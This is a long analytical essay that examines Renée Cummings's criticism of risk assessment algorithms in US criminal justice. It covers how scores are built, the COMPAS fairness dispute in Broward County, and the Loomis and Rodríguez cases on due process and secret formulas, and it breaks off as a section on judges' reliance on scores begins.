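# Renée Cummings on risk assessment algorithms in bail, sentencing and parole

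## Cummings's criticism and how risk scores work

A risk assessment tool is a formula or questionnaire that uses facts about a person to score their chance of being arrested again or missing a court date. Judges and parole boards in the United States use these scores when deciding on bail, sentences and parole. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces the idea to proposals from the 1920s. Renée Cummings, a criminologist and AI ethicist at the University of Virginia, is a public critic of these tools.

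Cummings grew up in Trinidad and Tobago and moved to the United States at 23. She trained in addiction counselling at Hunter College in New York, then took a master's degree in criminal justice at the city's John Jay College. According to John Jay College's *Alumna Renée Cummings ’06 Advances Social Justice*, she later worked as an international consultant, training police officers and magistrates. Tech Policy Press' *AI and Criminal Justice* (2022) reports that she joined the University of Virginia's School of Data Science in 2020 as its first data activist-in-residence, and the school now also lists her as a professor of practice. She is a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings, a Washington think tank, but sources differ on her role in its AI Equity Lab. Brookings' *Introducing the AI Equity Lab and the path toward more inclusive tech* (2024) names her as co-director, while the lab's own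 page at Brookings lists Nicol Turner Lee as its leader and credits Cummings with "key advisement". Some biographies still list Cummings as a member of an advisory board at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, but Carnegie Council's *Renée Cummings* describes her as a former member.

Cummings came to risk assessment algorithms after working as a therapist in New York City with people whom police had arrested over drug use. She told Partnering Leadership, a management podcast, that she noticed all of her clients had a criminal history. That led her to John Jay, where she wanted to find out whether the justice system treated people with addictions fairly. She has since worked on homicide and with prisoners, some of them serving life. While advising police on how to reduce violence, she kept seeing the phrase "algorithmic decision-making system" in research reports, looked into it, and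 found that it referred to risk assessment tools. In an episode of the podcast Pondering AI, apparently recorded in July 2026, she said she had entered the field about ten years earlier. She knew the kind of people the tools score, but her accounts of how she entered the field do not describe auditing a tool or following one client's score through a case.

### How a tool produces a score

Developers start by choosing an outcome to predict, commonly a new arrest within two years. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions*, a study of the New York State Parole Board, used any arrest, and separately any violent felony arrest, within three years. The choice can strongly affect who is rated as risky. Black and white Americans use marijuana at roughly equal rates, yet courts have convicted Black Americans of possession more often. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal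 justice*, in which Cummings had no part, explains that a model trained to predict those convictions will rate Black people as riskier for the same behaviour. Convictions for violent crime seem less prone to this problem because they appear to track actual rates of victimization.

Most tools combine court and demographic records about a person with a questionnaire that a court official or prison social worker goes through, according to The Appeal's *Risk assessment explained*. Statisticians then look for the weights that best match such facts to known outcomes in past cases. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) describes AI in this field as mostly conventional statistics, such as regression.

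An invented county can show the steps. It holds records on several thousand past defendants, and its tool uses three factors: being under 25, the number of earlier arrests (counting three at most), and having no job. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, gives a weight of 0.8 for youth, 0.4 for each earlier arrest and 0.4 for unemployment, with a starting value of −2. Dividing the weights by 0.4 turns them into whole points: 2 for youth, 1 per arrest, 1 for unemployment. For a person with T points, the estimated chance of a new arrest within two years is

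1 / (1 + e^(2 − 0.4T))

so that each extra point multiplies the odds by about 1.5. The county then cuts the scale into three bands.

| Points | Estimated chance of a new arrest | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | Low |
| 1 | 17% | Low |
| 2 | 23% | Medium |
| 3 | 31% | Medium |
| 4 | 40% | High |
| 5 | 50% | High |
| 6 | 60% | High |

A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests and no job gets 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points and the label "high". A 40-year-old with the same two arrests and a steady job gets 2 points and the label "medium".

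Of every hundred people with 5 points, a score labelled "high" here, police will arrest about fifty again, and the formula can't identify which fifty. A judge who sees only the label may well imagine a higher probability. In the Computing Community Consortium's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024), computing researchers warned that people typically overestimate the probabilities behind such labels, and that nobody should read a risk assessment as a prediction about an individual. Someone also has to choose the cut-offs, because the regression doesn't determine whether "high" should start at 4 points or 6.

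### What courts and parole boards do with the score

At bail, the score can affect whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely known pretrial tool, uses age, past misconduct and some other factors to produce separate scores for the risk of a new crime, a new violent crime and a failure to appear in court. A separate framework converts the scores into recommended release conditions, which get stricter as the risk rises, and the judge may disregard the recommendation. Koepke and Robinson, in *Danger Ahead*, argue that these frameworks contain crucial moral judgments that currently escape public scrutiny. That seems right, since 5 points in the invented county could lead to jail or to a weekly phone call, depending on a rule that isn't based on statistics.

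At sentencing, predictive data may affect how long a sentence lasts and whether the person serves it in prison or at home. *Punishing Risk* (2018), an article in *The Georgetown Law Journal*, describes this practice as gaining popularity. In prison, the data may determine where a person lives and which programmes they must complete. Pennsylvania's parole board began using machine-learning forecasts in 2013 to help decide whom to release, according to Chicago Booth.

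In all three settings a judge or a board makes the final decision. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, report that judges often treat algorithmic recommendations as advice in order to protect due process, a person's right to know the government's grounds and contest them before losing liberty. The studies that Brookings reviews give mixed evidence on how much this advice changes outcomes. After Mecklenburg County in North Carolina adopted the Public Safety Assessment in 2014, release rates rose without an increase in pretrial misconduct. Research on Kentucky between 2009 and 2016 found limited evidence that a tool reduced incarceration.

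### Cummings's four claims

Cummings has criticized risk scores almost entirely in interviews, talks and profiles, and she does not appear to have published a paper, report or testimony about the tools that courts use. The closest is *A Trauma-Informed Approach to Auditing Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (Cummings, 2023), a three-page statement to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023. It proposes a way of auditing algorithms in general, but does not discuss bail, sentencing or parole and gives no data. Columbia University's *Renee Cummings* describes a project on AI and criminal justice that was to include a book and a documentary, neither of which seems to have come out. Her research at the University of Virginia includes a tool for evaluating police technology, according to the university's *A Closer Look at Artificial Intelligence-Inspired Policing Technologies*.

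Her words therefore need to be read with some care. The Partnering Leadership episode is a reissue of an interview that seems to date from 2023, since she says the White House's 2022 blueprint for AI rights came out the year before. Its transcript was generated automatically and comes with a warning about errors.

Across these sources, Cummings argues that the tools overestimate risk and carry forward racism from old data, that the people they score cannot understand or challenge the result, and that institutions have given the tools too much power.

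In the Carnegie Council podcast *Artificial Intelligence, Justice, & the Rule of Law* (29 July 2021), Cummings said that algorithms in the justice system were "overestimating risks and creating zombie predictions". In 2026 she told Pondering AI that they overestimated the risks of "Black and Brown defendants" and of poor white defendants. She gave no figures either time. Koepke and Robinson use "zombie predictions" in an exact sense, for the predictions of a model that was trained on data from an older bail system. Such a model doesn't account for reforms that have since lowered the risk, so it may systematically overestimate it. If the invented county started a support programme that brought the real rate at 5 points down to 35%, its table would still show 50% until somebody refitted the weights.

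Cummings doesn't define the phrase, and "overestimate" could mean at least two other things. It could refer to false positives, the people labeled "high" whom police never arrest again. Even if the table is perfectly accurate, half of the people with 5 points are false positives. Or it could mean that judges read "high" as far above 50%. Comparing predicted and recorded arrest rates would test Koepke and Robinson's version, but it wouldn't show how judges read the label.

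Her charge of racism rests on where the data come from. In the same 2021 conversation, she said the algorithms were "codifying systemic racism". The UVA School of Data Science's *Data Ethicist Renée Cummings Finds Global Audience Promoting Ethical AI* reports that she called this "automating the status quo" in a Michigan talk in November 2022. She also objects to treating criminogenic factors, the conditions associated with offending, such as poverty and social exclusion, as data points for risk. Under the county's table, two unemployed 22-year-olds who behave identically can get different ratings because of where they live. One who lives on a heavily patrolled street and has two arrests gets 5 points and is rated "high", while one who lives on a quiet street and has no arrests gets 3 and is rated "medium".

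Warren and colleagues agree that applications relying on past arrests and charges tend to reproduce racial and socioeconomic disparities, but the real-world evidence they highlight concerns predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime for the police, in Los Angeles and Chicago. Stevenson and Cox add that the early designers of risk assessment drew on eugenic criminology, which blamed most crime on a supposedly inferior class of people. This history does not show that a present-day formula discriminates. That depends on how much of the racial gap in recorded arrests comes from policing and how much from offending, which Cummings does not try to separate. Her evidence is the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores people from 1 to 10, and other researchers dispute its findings.

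Her complaint about secrecy goes back to the John Jay College profile (undated, probably 2020), where she said people facing the system had "no way" of understanding the decisions made against them. In July 2026 she tied this to a defendant's right to face the accuser: "And that accuser was an algorithm." She blames trade secrets, and she also says that developers of opaque systems often cannot explain their own products. The second point applies much better to large neural networks than to most of these tools. Anyone could explain the county's table to a defendant in a few minutes if the county let him see it. Brookings also notes that many tools can show exactly how they reach a score, but that commercial vendors often withhold the details, as happened when Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin. Cummings's remedy suits that situation, because she wants each system to issue a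 report giving the reason for a decision and the variables behind it.

Cummings uses her strongest language about the power of algorithms. In the interview from about 2023, she said that if an algorithm denies someone bail or parole, or sets a sentence, "it means an algorithm has an extraordinary amount of power". By 2026 she was describing algorithms as "functioning as a judge". Taken literally, this is an overstatement, because a judge or a parole board still decides. It is more plausible as a description of cases where a judge nearly always follows the score and so has in effect handed over the decision. Cummings does not say how often that happens.

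Cummings also doesn't compare the tools with judges and boards working without them, which is a problem for her argument. Brookings describes a simulation by Jung and colleagues in a jurisdiction where some judges released about 50% of defendants and others almost 90%. If judges had used a checklist of only age and earlier failures to appear, they would have detained 30% fewer people, with no matching rise in misconduct. The New York parole study likewise starts from the problem that boards can refuse parole to low-risk prisoners who could safely go home. Cummings told John Jay College that algorithms were "denying people parole". Some of them may be, but a board that ignored the scores might deny parole to more people.

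She does not call for abolishing the tools. In 2021 she called data science "critical for the advancement of the criminal justice system", and in the Partnering Leadership interview she favoured early-warning systems to identify police officers with a pattern of violence. In the same interview she rejected algorithms whose decisions she cannot investigate and which leave people no redress. She wants human and machine judgment to work together, under rules on transparency and accountability. She remains critical of the results so far, and told Pondering AI that AI in criminal justice and policing has "overpromised and under-delivered". She does not specify what a court should do in the meantime with a tool that fails her conditions.

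## Fairness: the COMPAS scores in Broward County

Cummings told John Jay College that algorithms in the justice system were "overestimating recidivism risk" (the risk of a return to crime) and "racializing predictions". The most direct evidence on both claims comes from Broward County, Florida, where most defendants answered a COMPAS questionnaire on arrival at the jail. Cummings does not appear to have analysed the county's scores herself. In a 2021 conversation at the Carnegie Council, her fellow guest Nicholas Davis, a lawyer, mentioned COMPAS and added that she could say much more about it than he could. She replied with a point about the history of power in data sets. Her claims are therefore connected to the Broward figures mostly by argument, and the figures can only show how well the claims fit one tool in one county.

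### ProPublica's study and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters tested the scores. They used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the 11,757 people with pretrial scores, because Broward mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. They then matched these people by name and date of birth to court records running to April 2016. A check of 400 random cases found errors in just under 4%.

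The central comparison covers 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as higher risk because, according to the company's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in them than in low scores. Recidivism meant a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing.

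| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share labelled higher risk, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share labelled low risk, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value: share with a new arrest, among people labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

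Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a medium or high risk label. Of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest, 349 had one. COMPAS made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, giving a low risk label to nearly half of those whom police arrested again.

The gap remained when ProPublica used a higher cut-off, counting only the "high" label. Black defendants were then about three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives. Longer criminal records explain some of the gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the same data and found that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

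Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and now trades as equivant, ran its own analysis of ProPublica's data. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects the ProPublica conclusion of racial bias". According to Chouldechova's summary, the company argued that a higher-risk label had about the same predictive value for both groups. ProPublica's own figures of 63% and 59% support this. A separate reply by Anthony Flores and colleagues looked at calibration, which in this debate means that people with the same score have the same rate of new arrests whatever their race. Chouldechova found that COMPAS roughly met that standard too.

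If a score of 7 meant a 60% chance of arrest for a white defendant and 40% for a Black defendant, a judge would have to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. Judges in Broward had little need to do this, because a given score meant roughly the same chance of arrest for both groups.

### Why both sets of figures are correct

Chouldechova showed that the two findings belong together. For any tool that sorts people into higher and lower risk,

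FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where p is the base rate, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates.

The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the tool correctly labels a share 1 − FNR of them higher-risk. PPV is the share of higher-risk labels that are correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each correct higher-risk label. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct higher-risk labels, pN(1 − FNR), gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate.

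In a hypothetical example, a tool scores two groups of 3,000 people. It works equally well in both by Northpointe's measure, with a predictive value of 60%, and its false negative rate is 35% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| People with a new arrest | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Correct higher-risk labels | 975 | 780 |
| False higher-risk labels | 650 | 520 |
| People with no new arrest | 1,500 | 1,800 |
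| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Group A has more correct high-risk labels and the same ratio of false labels to correct ones, so it also has more false labels. It has fewer people without a new arrest, so a larger share of those people are falsely labeled high-risk. This can happen even if the developer's formula doesn't use group membership. When predictive values are equal and base rates differ, the two groups can have equal false positive and false negative rates only in trivial cases, such as a tool that produces no false positives.

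In Broward, the base rates of rearrest were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable once predictive values were about equal. If the predictive values and false negative rates had been identical for both groups, the base rates alone would have made the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The recorded ratio was higher, at 1.9, mainly because COMPAS gave a higher-risk label to 72% of rearrested Black defendants and only 52% of rearrested white defendants.

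A developer can choose which measure to give up. Chouldechova calculated that bringing the Black false positive rate down to the white level while keeping predictive values equal would require the false negative rate for Black defendants to rise from 28% to around 70%. The tool would then miss most of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ, for instance by setting a separate cut-off for each group. Her calculations suggest that even a small difference in predictive value would leave much more room to balance the error rates. With separate cut-offs, however, two people with the same score could get different labels because of their race.

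The effect of the imbalance depends on what a court does with the label. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which everyone labelled higher risk receives the maximum penalty and everyone else receives the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap in average penalty between the groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the label added twelve months, Black defendants with no later arrest would serve on average about two and a half months more than their white counterparts. Real judges don't follow such a rule. If the label led to help instead of a penalty, a person wrongly labelled higher risk might even benefit.

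### Which measure bears on fairness

The formula doesn't settle which measure a court should care about. Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, addressed this at a UVA Law panel on AI in sentencing, drawing on her paper *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. A predictive value is the share of people with a given score whose later behavior matched it, which helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant. Hellman argues that fairness generally concerns what people ought to do, so a measure of what to believe is a poor test of it. An error rate is the share of people who behaved a certain way whom the tool had labelled wrongly. She considers error rates relevant to fairness, although unequal rates only suggest unfairness.

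That last step is easy to overread, as a hypothetical change to the Broward figures shows. Suppose the police had booked another 1,000 Black residents who posed almost no risk, COMPAS had rated them all "low", and none had been arrested again. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to 29%, even though nobody else's score had changed and the police had treated Black residents worse.

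Even so, Hellman's distinction exposes a weakness in Northpointe's reply. Equal predictive value helps a judge who wants to know what a score means, but it doesn't answer Cummings's complaint, which is about Black defendants who would not have reoffended. They were about twice as likely as similar white defendants to be wrongly labeled high risk.

Hellman also suggested that a tool might become both more accurate and fairer if it explicitly took race into account. Most developers assume the law forbids this, but she thinks the constitutional question is more open. Chouldechova's separate cut-offs would raise the same question.

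### What the Broward data say about overestimation

The Broward data support Cummings if "overestimate" means that one group suffers more false alarms. The same pattern appears in the separate COMPAS score for violent crime, which had a false positive rate of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. That score raised many false alarms for everyone, since only about 20% of the people it rated medium or high risk were arrested for a violent crime within the next two years.

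A tool could also overestimate risk by predicting more arrests than police make. The Broward comparison cannot show whether COMPAS did this, because COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10, not a percentage, so there is no predicted rate to compare with the recorded one. ProPublica's statement that the risk COMPAS predicted for Black defendants was often above their real risk can be read as a claim of this kind, but it is based on false positive rates. A calibration test would not show it either, because Chouldechova defines calibration as equality between groups, and a tool could meet that definition while overstating everyone's risk.

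The data do allow a comparison between groups, and it goes against Cummings. In every risk category, Black defendants had new arrests somewhat more often than white defendants. Among people labelled "low", 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 29% of white defendants. COMPAS therefore did not exaggerate Black defendants' risk, as measured by arrests, relative to that of white defendants with the same label.

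Koepke and Robinson coined the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts that a bail reform has made out of date. These forecasts are a special case of predicting too many arrests or missed court dates. Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants with a certain score used to miss a court date, and that text-message reminders have cut the number to 18. The old tool still predicts 30%. If the county releases anyone whose risk is below 20%, a judge who follows the tool will detain all 100, although they now meet the county's standard for release. Because they are detained, the county gathers no new evidence about whether they would have come to court, so the mistake can persist.

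The Broward data cannot confirm or refute this, because ProPublica followed people whom the county had scored over two years and did not compare periods before and after a reform. Zombie predictions would also inflate the estimates for white defendants, so they would not create a racial disparity unless the reform had helped one group more than another.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

Cummings's deeper objection is to the records themselves. In *Humanity in AI with Renée Cummings*, a Pondering AI episode from before the 2026 one, she said that much of the data comes from "overpolicing already overpoliced communities". If she is right, a tool could predict arrests accurately and still overestimate how much more crime one group commits.

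Two hypothetical neighbourhoods each have 1,000 former defendants, 500 of whom commit a new offence. Police catch 80% of the offenders in the first neighbourhood, which they patrol heavily, and 60% in the second. The recorded reoffending rates are therefore 40% and 30%, although the true rate is 50% in both. A tool that matched those records perfectly would rate people in the first neighbourhood as riskier. Someone who checked it against later arrests would find nothing wrong, because the same policing produced both those arrests and the records used for the predictions.

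Chouldechova says a key limitation of her analysis is that researchers see only arrests, while the outcome that matters is a new offence. According to the FBI, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives may therefore have reoffended without getting caught. Arrest records can also exaggerate the difference in crime between groups, even if they understate crime in every group.

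Jessica Eaglin, a law professor at Indiana University, said at the UVA Law panel that police pay disproportionate attention to people who have already had contact with the justice system. A high score may partly predict that attention.

Nobody knows how much of the racial gap in Broward comes from policing. The violent crime figures offer a small clue, since police have less discretion over whether to treat a robbery as a crime than over whether to search someone for drugs. If minor arrests explained the whole disparity, one might expect it to shrink when only violent arrests count, but it did not. The base rates for violent crime were 14% for Black defendants and 9% for white defendants, and the ratio between the false positive rates was slightly larger than for crime in general. This is weak evidence, because a score for violent crime can still draw on earlier arrests of other kinds. Cummings's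 claim about policing is plausible, but the Broward data alone cannot establish it.

### Would more diverse data help?

In the John Jay profile, Cummings called for transparency and "diverse data sets" wherever courts use these systems, but she did not say what the data should contain. If she meant more people from minority groups, the remedy suits facial recognition better than risk scores. She has criticized facial recognition for failing to tell Black people apart, and a developer whose data has too few Black faces can collect more. Black defendants already made up just over half of the 7,214 people in ProPublica's comparison, so a county that trained a new tool on such records would not be short of Black cases. Adding more would make the estimate of how often police arrest people more precise, but it would not remove any bias in those arrests.

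More diverse data would not remove the conflict between fairness measures either. Chouldechova's formula holds for any data set, so a tool with equal predictive values will have unequal error rates as long as recorded base rates differ.

She could also have meant more kinds of information about each person, but that might make matters worse. Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024) reports on a study arguing that risk models may do better with less data. Postcodes, which Eaglin said Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had considered using as a factor, show how extra data could make a model worse. An address may well improve a prediction of arrest because police patrol some streets more than others, but for the same reason it may worsen a prediction of crime.

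Her remedy would be most useful if it drew on sources outside the arrest records, such as surveys of victims, to estimate how much policing distorts those records. Cummings does not propose this, but at the Carnegie Council she said she wanted developers to ask who collected the data, why, when and in what context. Asking when would help them catch a zombie prediction, and asking why might reveal that a record reflects a policing campaign. On Pondering AI she also said that people must "de-bias" the mind as well as the data. That may improve developers' choices, but they would still have to decide which error rate to accept.

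### Evidence beyond Broward

Much of the research on bias in risk assessment tools uses the COMPAS data from Broward County. In *Efficiency vs. Equity*, Atkinson and Casagrande (2026) reviewed 56 studies of risk assessment in the US adult justice system. They report that 79% concluded that the tools do or can contribute to bias, most often naming historical court records as the source. But 36 of the 56 studies used the Broward data as evidence for or against bias, and of the 44 that found actual or potential bias, only 12 made the case without it. Repeated analyses of the same defendants are not independent confirmations. The 79% also includes studies that concluded only that the tools can contribute to bias, which is a much weaker finding than that they do.

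The data are also more than a decade old. Atkinson and Casagrande doubt that the data represent the tools courts use now, some of which developers have revised in response to the COMPAS dispute, and they call for more research on other tools. None of the studies they reviewed reported that courts were using deep learning for risk assessment, and most of the tools still use simple methods such as logistic regression, so the review does not show that the technology has become harder to inspect. In 61% of the studies, the researchers named less bias as a possible benefit.

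A better balanced formula might change little in court. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that critics should examine the institutions that use them. Atkinson and Casagrande describe an example from Virginia, where the use of risk assessment in sentencing during the 2000s led to longer sentences for Black and young defendants. But judges there sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, and equal error rates would not have prevented that.

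## Due process and explainability: Eric Loomis and Glenn Rodríguez

Even with balanced error rates, a defendant could be unable to check his score. On Pondering AI in 2026, Cummings called due process "the spirit that brought me into AI". She argues that people cannot contest a decision they cannot understand, and that a company's trade secrets should not take priority over a defendant's civil rights. In 2021 she told the Carnegie Council podcast that "it is our right to understand the technologies that are being used". Her proposed report of reasons and variables would at least partly address both complaints.

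She uses "due process" more broadly than a court would. On Pondering AI, she applies it to almost any question about who gets a fair chance, including outside the courts. Her comparison of the algorithm to an accuser is also loose, because a defendant awaiting sentence has already been convicted, and in Wisconsin the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. Eric Loomis relied instead on the right to be sentenced on accurate information.

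### Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, charged Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting, saying he had driven the car. He denied any part in the shooting. In 2013 he pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three on terms that let the judge still consider them. The judge gave him six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

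Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with Loomis's COMPAS scores, which were high for pretrial risk, general recidivism and violent recidivism. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison, but the prosecutor cited them. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

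Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula secret, that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that using the scores at sentencing carried a "tremendous risk of over estimating an individual's risk", which is similar to Cummings's complaint. Thompson added that the judge did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

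In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments without a dissent. On secrecy, it said Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about his record. The answers included twelve earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could have corrected any wrong answers, or argued that other facts made the score misleading.

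This is the weakest part of the ruling, because a defendant can verify his answers without knowing how the formula weighs them. The 22-year-old in the invented county could confirm his age, his two arrests and his unemployment without learning that his age accounted for two of his five points. He therefore could not argue that the county gave too much weight to youth.

Loomis and the state also disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis believed it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. Neither could settle the point because Northpointe would not disclose the method. The court nevertheless concluded that using sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown the judge relied on his sex. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few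 answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief, though Abrahamson wrote that it "needed all the help it could get."

The trial judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS probably decided the case. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* points out a paradox in this reasoning. If a judge may use a secret score only when it changes nothing, there is no reason to use it, and if it might change something, the due process question remains. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge, made the same objection on the UVA Law panel when he asked, "So why did we have the algorithm, right?"

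The court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely be supervised in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge that:

- the company has withheld how it weighs the factors;
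- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- COMPAS was developed for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

These warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they give the defendant nothing new to use in challenging the score. The limits are also hard to enforce. The trial judge cited the score when he ruled out probation, which comes close to using it to decide on prison, but the court accepted this because he also gave other reasons.

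In October 2016 Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, according to SCOTUSblog's docket for *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. The court declined in June 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without setting a national rule.

Brookings describes a Kansas case in which the court went further. John Walls, who had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, was allowed to see only a summary of his scores on another tool, the LSI-R. The appeals court ruled that withholding the questions and answers violated due process, because he could not challenge information used to set the conditions of his probation, and ordered a new sentencing. The ruling is compatible with the one in Loomis's case, because Walls won access to roughly what Loomis already had and neither man got the formula.

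Cummings's report would have helped Loomis only if it had included the weights, because a list of variables would have told him little he didn't know. The weights would have settled the dispute over how the algorithm used sex and given his expert something to test. They probably would not have shortened his sentence, given his record and the judge's statement.

### Rodríguez's parole hearing

Glenn Rodríguez could point to a specific mistake. Police arrested him at sixteen over an armed robbery of a car dealership that left an employee dead, and he was convicted of second-degree murder. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, trained service dogs for wounded veterans and volunteered with a youth programme for eleven years. He had a job and a home waiting for him. Rebecca Wexler, a Legal Aid lawyer he wrote to from prison, tells his story in Washington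 Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017).

New York's parole board turned Rodríguez down in July 2016. One significant concern was his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct", a different score from the recidivism score that ProPublica tested in Broward. New York's version of COMPAS took account of a prisoner's official disciplinary record, but question 19 also asked the evaluator, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked "yes", even though his recent record was clean.

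Rodríguez could see the wrong answer, but Northpointe's secrecy prevented him from looking up how much it had added to his score. Comparing COMPAS reports with other prisoners gave him a good idea of its effect. One man's answers matched his own except on question 19. When staff reassessed another prisoner and changed that answer from "yes" to "no", his score fell from 8 to 1. This doesn't prove what Rodríguez's own score would have been, but it is strong evidence that the answer had a large effect.

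It also persuaded the prison's rehabilitation coordinator. In September 2016 she wrote to him that the answer should be changed and that the original assessment should not go before the board again. Nobody corrected the answer, even after he filed a formal grievance. In January 2017 he appeared with the same score, and this time the board granted him parole. One commissioner told him he was still young enough to rebuild his life.

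The mistake may well have kept Rodríguez in prison for six more months, since the first panel named the score as a concern. But the second panel released him despite the score, so it did not determine the result.

A report that included the weights would have spared Rodríguez the work of figuring them out. He needed redress more, and Cummings also demanded it on Partnering Leadership, but she did not describe a procedure for providing it. In his case, a procedure would have needed a deadline for correcting the answer and a rule against using the disputed score in the meantime. An explanation alone would have left him where he was in September 2016, when a staff member agreed with him but his score stayed the same.

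New York's parole board kept using COMPAS. In a 2023 op-ed, the law professor Martha Rayner criticised the lack of transparency around it, according to Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023).

### Trade secrets and open formulas

Companies defend secrecy by saying that disclosure would let competitors copy their products. Wexler responds in Washington Monthly that a court can order a company to show its method only to the defence, with penalties for leaks, as judges often do in commercial lawsuits. The maker of STRmix, a DNA analysis program, already gives defendants access on these terms and claims 54% of the US market. Secrecy can also hide faults. When a federal judge made New York City's medical examiner disclose the code of its own DNA software, expert witnesses found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

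These examples concern DNA evidence, but the same commercial argument applies to risk scores. A protective order would have suited Loomis, who had a lawyer and an expert witness. It would have done much less for Rodríguez, who was writing to lawyers from a maximum-security prison and needed a formula anyone could look up.

Publishing a risk assessment formula should often be easy. Alex Chohlas-Wood, then director of the Stanford Computational Policy Lab, told the UVA Law panel that most of these tools are simple enough to work out "on the back of a napkin". He agreed that keeping them secret is a problem, but argued that defendants can see exactly how a court measures risk when the formula is open, whereas a judge's private estimate is much harder to examine. Deborah Hellman made a similar point, calling the judge's mind a "little black box" too.

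This mostly supports Cummings, because she objects to opaque algorithms, though it is a good reply to anyone who objects to algorithms as such. It also means a county could print its points table on the back of the form, a cheaper remedy than a separate report for each person.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that secret formulas predict no better than interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow. If she is right, accuracy is not a reason to tolerate secrecy. She and Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, have argued that defendants should have a right to interpretable models. Abrahamson's opinion in the Loomis case cites a 2014 study in which Sheldon Zhang and colleagues found that a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests performed as well as COMPAS.

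The scoring rules for the Public Safety Assessment, which leave out race and sex, are public, so a defendant can work out his own score and spot a wrong entry. But he cannot do much about a correct entry that reflects how heavily police patrolled his street. Jessica Eaglin, also on the UVA Law panel, said technical transparency falls short for this kind of reason. She wants the public, especially the communities most affected, to have a say in what a tool predicts and which data it uses.

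### How much power the scores have

Researchers can partly test Cummings's claim that algorithms hold "an extraordinary amount of power" by measuring how much judges change their decisions when they see a score.

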